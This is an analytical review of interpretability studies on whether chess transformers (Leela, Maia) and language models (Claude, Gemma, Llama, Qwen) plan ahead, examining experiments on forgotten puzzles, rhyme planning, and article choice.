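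Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move at layer 12 as positional, but the same move gives mate two moves later. Leela scores a move from its starting and destination squares, so activations that represented the rook's later arrival on h6 could appear in the lens as a high probability for playing the rook there now. A high probability in a middle layer therefore doesn't always mean that the network has evaluated that move as the best immediate move.

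### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They applied the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but the researchers ran their causal experiments only on the original one.

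In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the filtered set, about three quarters of the correct moves give check and a similar share are captures, but in 68.3% of cases Leela's choice is a quiet move that does neither. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In forgotten puzzles, the network mostly loses the correct move at the very end. The correct move has the highest probability in 43.7% of these puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14. Only the MLP of layer 14 then remains, and by definition none of these puzzles is solved after it. So the last attention step seems to help on balance, and the last MLP then displaces the correct move from first place.

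In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. The researchers obtained these values by playing each move and running the network again on the new position. On the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average winning chance of 21.6% and an average losing chance of 36.3%. After the correct move, the winning chance rises to 75.6%. The 97.0% figure therefore shows that Leela can identify a good position one move later, but not that it had already computed the win in the pass that chose the wrong move.

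### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

A middle layer might also rank the right move first without looking ahead. Early layers favour captures, and many of the solutions are captures, so this preference would sometimes pick the right move by luck. To test whether look-ahead plays a part, Sandmann and colleagues used the forgotten puzzles to repeat Jenner and colleagues' three main experiments.

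The results followed the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the landing square of the 3rd move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move much more than patching other squares. In 61.6% of puzzles, the link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square in attention head L12H12 mattered more than the head's other 4,095 links combined. Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

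These interventions measure changes in the probability that the correct move still has in the output, which has a median of 15.9%. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the link in L12H12 lowered this probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This shows that the remaining probability depends on look-ahead, but not that look-ahead had ranked the correct move first in earlier layers.

A further experiment tests that more directly. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the puzzles they could test met this criterion. In 2,068 of those, the correct move ranked first at layer 13. When the researchers cut the link in L12H12 and read layer 13 again, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the 2,068. The figure was 9.8% when they instead cut all the other links in the head, and 5.8% when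 they cut only the strongest other link. When they cut both the L12H12 link and the corresponding link in a second head, L13H3, it was 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matching control.

In a substantial minority of these puzzles, then, look-ahead helps rank the winning move first, but the network still outputs a different move. The true share may be higher, because information about the 3rd move could also travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, a heuristic that favours checks and captures may have been enough to rank the winning move first. This experiment therefore does not fully support the paper's general description of forgotten puzzles as algorithmic solutions that Leela overrides.

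Look-ahead in Leela contributes to a score that other computations also affect and can outweigh. The earlier evidence shows that Leela represents a future move and that its output depends on this representation, but it does not establish that the representation determines the choice. For the same reason, a wrong move is not good evidence that the network failed to look ahead.

### Testing the safety explanation

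Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to "safety priors", meaning learned preferences for cautious play that usually help but are wrong in these positions. They measured such preferences with hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, including the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. For a term c and layer ℓ, they computed

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

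where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. The result is the average change in c if one chose moves according to that layer. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the errors, the researchers steered against it. They calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it on all 64 squares after layer 13, at half the typical size of the activations. The share of solved puzzles in the general set rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved. The same intervention recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles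 not used to choose these settings.

This large effect does not by itself confirm the explanation, because the correct moves in these puzzles have several things in common. There are at least four alternatives:

- **Any disturbance might help.** If the last layer is unreliable in these positions, random changes could also restore some correct moves. The researchers tried 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way, and these helped far less.
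- **Training might favour the quiet move.** Leela's policy learns from search results, so the search itself might choose the quiet move. The researchers reran the training search on every forgotten puzzle, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Leela's error is therefore not what its training target asks for.
- **Steering might simply favour forcing moves.** The first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a general push towards such moves would recover many of them. Evaluation terms that distinguish these types of move better did tend to work better for steering. Three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts, but the player's own king safety was only slightly better.
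- **The last layer might make a specific mistake.** It could wrongly conclude that a particular sacrifice fails, without having any general preference against sacrifices.

The third alternative is still plausible as part of the explanation. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so in those cases it was not recovering a move that some layer had already ranked first. It may have strengthened a line that Leela represented weakly, or made forcing moves more likely in a set of puzzles where they are usually right. Testing positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would help distinguish these possibilities.

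The fourth is harder to exclude. The figures for the two filtered sets imply that the last layer moves the correct move out of first place in 3,781 puzzles and into first place in about 5,500. Because the filter favours sacrifices in both sets, a uniform preference for safe moves can't fully explain this. The last layer must respond to something that differs between positions, whether through a more selective preference or a faulty calculation. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise account of how the network implements the preference.

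One result does support an override at the end of the network. Steering as early as layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. When steering recovered a forgotten puzzle, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in log-odds appeared in the final layer. Steering seems to have weakened the late change rather than helped earlier layers find a better answer. The evidence for a late override is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that a preference for safety fully explains it.

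### Tracing moves through sparse features

Layer readings show when a move gains or loses probability, but not what information causes the change. To find that information, Lin, Jin and colleagues decomposed a newer Leela network, BT4, into sparse features in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). (They are a different team from the one that studied OthelloGPT's heuristics.) BT4 also has 15 layers, but its residual streams are wider, with 1,024 numbers per square. In a single pass without search, it solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five.

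The researchers replaced each MLP with a transcoder and each attention layer with a similar sparse module. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. An attention feature works like an attention head whose value on each square is one number instead of a vector. Its activation is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each term shows how much one square contributed. For example, a feature might be active on h7 mostly because of a bishop on d3.

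To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove the active features one at a time and measure how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, then test how removing an earlier feature changes the activation of each later one. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. Unlike the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, it covers computation inside attention as well as the MLPs.

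Their main example is a position in which White can mate at once with Qxh7. A bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's rook on f7 can't capture it. Yet BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives the pawn capture fxg7+. The graph contains features that carry information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square, and a feature that marks squares the black rook defends. When the researchers copied this last feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

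The most surprising feature detects White's own pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the mate. Removing this feature had almost the same effect as taking the pawn off the board. The table gives each move's raw score, with its probability in brackets.

| Condition | Qxh7 mate | fxg7+ | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 2.04 (28.8%) | 2.26 (35.8%) | 1.95 (26.1%) |
| g2 pawn taken off the board | 3.59 (91.7%) | −2.29 (0.3%) | −1.42 (0.6%) |
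| Pawn feature removed | 3.53 (90.6%) | −0.79 (1.2%) | −2.24 (0.3%) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overestimates the defensive value of the pawn and therefore chooses too cautiously, which recalls the safety explanation for forgotten puzzles. Removing the pawn feature does make the mate more probable, but much of this effect comes from BT4 rating the other moves lower. The mate's raw score rises by 1.49, which alone would increase its probability to about 64%. The scores of its two rivals fall by 3.05 and 4.19, and those changes alone would increase it to about 70%. BT4 may be right to rate these moves lower without the pawn, since the pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shields the king.

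The researchers tested their explanation by changing features further along the proposed chain. Suppressing a feature linked to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with nearly 62 for the pawn feature. Making g7 appear vulnerable to Black's rook lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points. Both effects are in the expected direction but leave most of the change unexplained. The experiment provides convincing evidence that the feature represents the pawn, but it shows much less about why the pawn matters so much.

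A mate in one is also a poor test of look-ahead, since there is no later move to represent. In another, more relevant example, White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can mate on h4, as in the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues. The pathway for the knight move contains a group of features on h4 that respond to rook attacks, and a late attention feature that carries information from h4 back to g6. This is evidence of the same mechanism in a second Leela network, and it comes from a method that was not set up to find it. However, it is only one position, and the replacement modules are imperfect. They reproduce attention least accurately in the middle layers, so the analysis could easily miss some of the information moving between squares.

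### Separate features and the comparison of moves

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the pathways of a position's two most probable moves have in common. Path overlap takes the 100 most influential features for each move and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. If V₁ and V₂ are the two sets,

O = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

The right-hand column below converts the average overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

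| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Clear favourite (probabilities differ by at least 0.8) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Close choice (probabilities differ by at most 0.2) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Two further measures describe how features affect one another. Path cohesion is the average relative change in a later feature when the researchers remove an earlier feature from the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average when the earlier feature comes from a different pathway. In positions with a clear favourite, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this pattern as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

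Some of the separation follows from the design of the network and the measurements. Because of how Leela scores moves, information about moves between different squares has to end up in different places. The researchers found that in the later layers, the influential features are concentrated on a move's own two squares. When two moves share most of the probability, removing a feature that supports one will usually make the other more likely. If the ranking favours features that support a move, few features can rank highly for both. The g2 pawn's feature, for example, strongly affects all three candidate moves, but it supports two of them and counts against the third.

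The very low overlap in clear positions calls for particular caution. If the two moves' probabilities differ by at least 0.8, the second move can have at most 10%, and often has far less. Tiny changes may therefore determine which 100 features rank as most influential for it. Lin and colleagues mainly traced moves with probabilities above 25%, because less likely moves are more vulnerable to noise.

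Even if the separation is real, it does not show that BT4 compares lines of play. A network that used one set of heuristics to score a knight move and another to score a queen move would also have separate pathways. Low coupling doesn't rule out search either, since a program can evaluate each line separately and compare only the final scores. The pathways would be evidence for search if they represented the future moves that follow each candidate, including the opponent's best replies, and if those representations affected the candidates' scores. The overlap, cohesion and coupling figures don't distinguish features for future moves from features for the current board. They are consistent with the two-line experiments on the older network, where L12H12 mostly handled each line independently, but they don't resolve what those experiments left open.

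### Skill level and depth in Maia

Unlike Leela, which learns to play as well as possible, the chess transformer Maia-3 predicts human players' moves. Its input includes a skill rating, so researchers can change how strongly it plays without changing its weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied a version with 23 million parameters, eight layers and 16 attention heads per layer. Litman removed each head's output in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and recorded how much the raw score of a chosen move changed.

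He summarised the results as a causal centre of mass,

D = Σ_ℓ ℓ M_ℓ / Σ_ℓ M_ℓ

where M_ℓ is the total size of the changes caused by removing the heads in layer ℓ. Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 and one in layer 5, and removing either changes the score by 0.6. Then D is 3.5. If a higher rating triples the effect of the deeper head and leaves the other unchanged, D rises to 4.25, although no computation has moved from one layer to another.

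This is close to what Litman found. He focused on forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was Maia's top move at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect. For knight forks, the effects of one head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 grew four- to eightfold, and the two heads together accounted for about 30% of the total at the highest rating.

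Blunders become less likely as the rating rises, yet their centre of mass also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so the shift doesn't only reflect growing confidence in good moves. A separate measurement with the logit lens found that forks reached 75% of their final score later in the network at higher ratings.

Litman notes that human players plan deeper as they gain expertise, but the extra depth here is measured in network layers, not in moves ahead. If it came from looking further ahead, one would expect a larger shift for longer tactics. Mates in one, two and three moved deeper by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers more than the best alternative moves in the same positions, with overlapping margins of error, so the shift did not clearly grow with the length of the tactic. Sacrifices, which gave the clearest evidence of look-ahead in Leela, showed no extra shift.

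Maia uses the same weights at every skill level but relies on different heads depending on the requested skill, so a head that matters in strong play may matter little when the network imitates a beginner. This may limit how far a result about one set of components generalises. Litman did not test whether Maia represents future moves. Repeating the patching and probing experiments at ratings of 700 and 2500 would show whether look-ahead grows with skill when the weights stay the same.

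## Tracing and steering a planned rhyme word in language models

In a chess puzzle, researchers know which future move to look for, but they have no such target in ordinary prose, where a sentence can usually end in many ways. A rhyming couplet is closer to the puzzle because once the first line ends in "grab it", only a few words can end the second, though its opening words remain almost free. A model that selects "rabbit" before starting the second line can write one in which a rabbit makes sense. If the model leaves the rhyme until the end, there may be no rhyming word that fits what it has already written. Couplets also make experiments easy to check, since researchers can change the required rhyme by changing one word, and can examine the last word separately from the words before it.

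A language model could produce good rhymes without planning, by writing a sensible line and then picking a last word that both rhymes and fits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this and set out to show that it did not plan. They thought they would find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, that met at the last word.

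### Candidate words at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues instead found important parts of the computation at the line break after "grab it". They traced the output "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. Features for the sound of "it" led to features at the line break for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These supported features at the end of the second line that promoted "rabbit" as the next word. Other features promoted only part of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab".

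When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to an animal. The researchers also traced the word "like" in the original line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the "rabbit" features had contributed to that word through features that respond to text just before phrases such as "like a". The planned ending therefore helped produce the words before it, as the definition of planning requires.

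To test whether the location matters, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppression should have little effect elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. But injecting "green" also failed at other positions, which suggests that the feature does not simply make the model output "green" next, and that later positions have to get this information from the line break.

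They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed "Boxes of books, a reader's delight" with "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One published success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal at least as much as the word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined without injecting anything. They could not tell whether their method had missed the features in the other half or the model had not planned.

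### How the graph was built and what it leaves out

The chain from "it" to "rabbit" comes from an attribution graph, so it describes the replacement model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The replacement model substitutes the features of a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Each feature sits in one layer but can contribute directly to any later layer. For each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and group related features by hand under labels such as "rabbit".

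The error nodes have no interpretation, so the graph doesn't explain any part of the computation that runs through them. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the attention heads at the end attended to the line break. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add them to the graphs.

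Cross-layer transcoders may also distort the order of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a small logical model whose workings are known. In that model, a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output, and the usual penalty for using many features encourages this. Evidence for the same problem in real language models is still preliminary, but this possible distortion makes the exact route from sound to candidate word to output less certain than the effect of the line-break features on the text.

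The main evidence therefore comes from interventions on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the interpretation to the results. Their procedure holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer match the graph's predictions by construction, and this agreement does not confirm the graph. The researchers regard changes in the model's output as the most important check, and the lines the model wrote under intervention changed as predicted.

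### Late injections in two small open models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to verify the finding on Google's Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), two open models with public cross-layer transcoders. To find suitable features, he compared every feature's output direction with the model's vocabulary and looked up the matching words in a pronouncing dictionary. This yielded 98 words in 35 rhyme groups for Gemma and 28 words in 12 groups for Llama.

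His prompts contain three complete lines of verse and most of a fourth. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected one for "around", at each position in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word rose to 45.7% with the injection at the last position, but stayed near one in 20 million with the injection at any other position. In Llama, the highest probability reached this way was 77.7%, for the word "that".

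The single sharp peak resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Lindsey and colleagues found theirs at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, whereas Jacopin found his immediately before the rhyme. In the first version of his paper, Jacopin called this position the planning site. In a July 2026 correction, he renamed it the commitment site and added that, in later experiments, the line break had no causal effect in either model.

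The study confirms that the intervention works at only one position, but because of this difference it does not show that these models plan a line around its last word. A feature that promotes "around" will naturally affect the next word most when someone injects it right before that word, which leaves no words in between for it to shape. Under the definition that Nainani and colleagues use, this would be improvisation.

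The 70% figures in the two studies measure different things. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In Gemma, the word's probability was highest at the last position, however low it was there, in 70% of the 136 combinations of prompt and injected word. The probability reached 10% in only nine combinations and stayed below one in a million in 98.

Jacopin also measured attention, which the original graphs did not explain. In Gemma, one head in layer 21 changed more than any other when he suppressed one rhyme and injected another. Its attention to the position he was tracking fell from 0.316 to 0.270. He concludes that this head helps carry the decision to the output. But the change in attention may be a side effect, and showing that the rhyme depends on this head would require removing the head or replacing its output. The main measurements also come from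 a single prompt.

Jacopin claims more broadly that transformers commit to an answer early and that no later layer corrects it. He calls this pattern prolepsis and also reports it for factual recall. To test the claim, he injected "around" from layer 22 onwards and a competing feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25. Even at twice the strength, "back" stayed at about 0.001%. The head in layer 21 did not respond, but it could not have, because layer 21 runs before layer 23. The injection of "around" also continued through the last layers, so "back" was competing with an intervention that was still active. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether later layers can reverse a decision the model made without intervention.

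### Steering whole rhyme families

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This is a different study from the one by Ma and Rui, despite the similar names and titles. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had another language model write 105 first lines for each. For each family, they used 85 lines to build steering vectors and 20 for testing.

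To steer from rhymes for "night" to rhymes for "lake", they take the activations at the last word of the first line, after a given layer, and average them over the 85 lines of each family. The steering vector is

s = 1.5 × (average for "lake" lines − average for "night" lines)

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual lines, such as their subject. The researchers added s to the residual stream at one position in one layer, then let the model write the next line as usual. They also built similar vectors for the line break, tried different layers, and kept the combination of layer and position with the largest effect.

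In another example, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B continues it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering the model towards words that rhyme with "pain" makes "sun and rain" a more likely ending than "every trick".

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents properties of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. They measure forward planning by how often a steered line ends in the target rhyme, over 1,000 lines for each condition. In almost all the models, steered lines ended in the target rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. The clearest exceptions were the versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction training, which were among the worst at rhyming.

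The test for backward planning deletes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model complete the rest. If the model still produces the intended rhyme, the remaining words must have led it there, because it hasn't seen the line that required the rhyme. With lines written without steering, all 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

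A line can also score well on this test even if the model hasn't prepared the rhyme. For example, a first line about stars at night tends to be followed by a second about light. Steering reduces this problem because it changes the target rhyme while keeping the first line's subject the same. The test also can't show how early the influence begins, since "sun and" is enough to bring back "rain".

The researchers therefore also compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each position in the same unsteered line. They recorded where the most probable next word changed, and where the whole distribution shifted strongly. For the second measure, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

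D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible next token, and counted positions where D exceeded 1. Larger models and those with instruction training tended to change at more positions.

In Gemma 2 9B, the planned rhyme seems to influence the text mostly towards the end of the second line, rather than throughout it. Throughout the second line, two attention heads read from the last word of the first line and from the line break, but they contribute much to the output only at a few positions, usually late ones. In four couplets, copying the steered activations of just these two heads into an unsteered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice of the next word.

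### Where the rhyme information sits

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This fits Jacopin's later finding that the line break has no effect in the two small models he studied.

The steering position affects how to interpret the result. A model has to represent the sound of "brick" at that word to keep track of the text. Changing that sound changes the required rhyme, so a model that improvised would also end its next line in a word like "rain". When steering is applied at the last word of the first line, only changes to the words before the rhyme in the next line are evidence of planning. An effect at the line break is somewhat stronger evidence of preparation because the model has moved the information to a separate position just before the new line, although it may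 have stored only the required sound there.

The open models seem to represent the rhyme sound more firmly than any particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which belong to the same rhyme family. On their one test prompt, steering changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit". A specific word such as "rabbit" gives the model something to write about, which a
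 rhyme sound alone does not.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters. Their evidence supports this if a rhyme family counts as a goal and any measurable influence on the preceding words counts as working towards it. Studies with stricter criteria find planning mainly in larger models.

### Planning an answer and its article

Rhyme may be a special case, so Maar and colleagues also tested short answers to questions. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and built a steering vector for each pair from questions that suggest one noun or the other. Then they applied the vector at or near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer.

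When the researchers steered a model towards "whale" on a question about elephants, it answered "whale" more often and also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. Steering therefore affected the article before the noun as well as the noun itself. The researchers found this pattern in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced that noun much less often than a question about it did. Steering worked better with neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either animal could answer.

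Only the article separates the start of the answer from the noun, so the distance is short. Steering might also change both the article and the noun without the planned noun determining the article. To look into this, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if someone had 7 and lost 4. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number.

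| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

The first row is evidence for separate mechanisms. Steering changed the verb in more than half the cases but never changed the number, so the model can evidently prepare a verb form without a matching answer. In the second row, the verb and the number changed about equally often. For the question about keys, steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%.

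As a control, the researchers left the activations alone and added "is" to the text. The model never continued with "1", so the new verb can't have caused the wrong number by itself. Steering must have changed something about the answer directly. This supports planning in that example, but the first row shows that the same model doesn't always work this way.

### Can steering create the plan it finds?

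In many of these experiments, the researchers supply the goal themselves. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, injected a feature for "green" into a model writing a poem about books, where nothing else called for that ending. The result shows that the model can write towards such an ending, but it doesn't show that the model would have chosen an ending in advance without steering, because the steering may have created the plan.

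The published figures are consistent with this. Injection worked in 70% of cases, yet the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. An injected feature may also act as a topic. A model steered towards "rabbit" will tend to write about rabbits, and because lines of verse often end in a noun, the word may come last without the model having planned it. Measuring how often the injected word also appeared in the middle of a line would help test this explanation.

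Suppressing a representation the model formed by itself gives better evidence. The "rabbit" features were active before anyone intervened, and the line changed when the researchers suppressed them. But they usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, not to zero. This may push the model away from rabbits, which could change the line more than just removing the plan would.

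The steering vectors of Maar and colleagues are less artificial because they come from differences between ordinary, unsteered activations. Multiplying them by 1.5 exaggerates the differences, though the researchers report that a multiplier of 1 often works as well. The vectors show that the information is present in ordinary runs, which is unsurprising at a word whose sound the model has just read.

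Some of their results don't depend on steering at all:

- Unsteered lines led back to their rhyme more often than chance in every model, though shared subjects may explain part of this.
- Gemma 3 27B rhymed poorly when the researchers stopped later positions from attending to both the last word and the line break. With either one available, it still did well, but the words in between led back to the rhyme most reliably when it could use both.
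- In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to be active at the line break after the first line of such a couplet, when a rhyme is due, but not at the break after the second.

The sparse feature is good evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme without help, but it represents a sound already in the text rather than a particular upcoming word.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports the objection most directly. In its experiments, models frequently picked out the rhyme early, yet planning over longer distances was rare, even in the large ones. Steering can elicit some planning, and it elicits more in larger models. The paper uses the same definition and the same "accountant" example as Hanna and Ameisen, so the two should probably not count as independent evidence.

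Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether steering changes the middle of the line more than random sampling does. They counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before diverging, and compared this with lines that differed only because of random sampling. Steering had the larger effect in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect in the larger models. The test does not answer the objection, because it measures how the models respond to a goal the researchers supplied.

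Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model must already have been able to write towards an injected word. It would be odd for a model to learn this from ordinary text and never use it. But the ability may have developed for something more general, such as keeping to a topic. The steering experiments are therefore much better evidence that models can write towards a given ending than of how often they choose one in advance.

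### A reading from a newer model

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a more recent method that reads activations without changing them. One language model translates an activation into ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the system produced descriptions of a plan to end with "rabbit" before Claude reached that word.

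Nobody had injected the rhyme, so steering can't have created it. Like a probe's results, however, the descriptions alone don't show that the model used the information. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that such descriptions can contain false claims and vary by layer. It also reports that editing the descriptions changed the model's output in specific examples, so the method can also provide causal evidence.

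The choice of rhyme is a further weakness because Anthropic had published its rabbit couplet in March 2025, and a newer model may have seen it, or discussions of it, during training. A model that remembered the line could represent "rabbit" early without working out a rhyme. An unpublished couplet would make a cleaner test.

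## How planning differs with model size, model family and task

Maar and colleagues report that all 23 language models they tested plan their rhymes, including the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters. Three other groups studied open models from some of the same families and found planning only in larger models, only in one family, or only on some tasks. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups used different criteria for what counts as planning and intervened in different places.

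### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and influences the words before it (backward planning). They tested for both in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In their simplest task, the model writes only one word before the planned one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. Because "a" is much more common, a model that doesn't work out the noun ahead of time does best by always writing "a".

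Hanna and Ameisen traced how the largest of the five models produces "an". At the word "is", sparse features for accountants are already active. They activate features that promote "acc", the beginning of "accountant", which in turn help activate features that promote "an". The model then writes "an accountant".

To check this, the researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero where a model had chosen the correct article, which made "an" less probable. Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied those features by five, which made "an" much more probable. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

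Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accountant features promote "an" directly by repeating the changes while holding all other features fixed. Zeroing the accountant features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so the effect depends largely on the intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would not require planning. This is less plausible in their second task, where the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1".

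The table shows how often the models chose the rarer form when it was correct.

| Task | Rarer form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "an" | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising with size, over 80% at 14B |
| "is" or "are" | "is" | Mostly wrong at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, always right from 8B |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | "la" | Rises with size but never exceeds 60% |

The small models can do the arithmetic, but they have trouble with "is" because they do not use the result to choose the word before it. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the small models gave the right number nearly every time, including after the wrong verb, which led to sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

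Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters are in between. Boosting their features for the planned noun helps them produce "an", so those features do influence the article. But far fewer of them are active when the models get "an" wrong than when they get it right, while the 14-billion-parameter model has many of them active in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen describe the mid-sized models' mechanism as nascent.

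Instruction training and language also matter, as well as size. Versions of the models without instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is". The researchers suggest that choosing "an" depends on the kind of text in general training, whereas choosing "is" also involves mathematics, which instruction training emphasises. In Spanish, the models had few features for the planned noun, and intervening on those features had little effect.

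The researchers also tried ten Chinese sentences in which a noun requires a particular measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They suppressed the features for the planned noun and activated those from another sentence. The smallest model then produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest did so in 52%. The effect was about half as large when they held later features fixed, so a noun's meaning may promote some measure words directly.

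### Couplets and steered prose

A model writing a rhyming couplet has a whole line in which to prepare the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. The figure rises to about 80% if matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page", also count.

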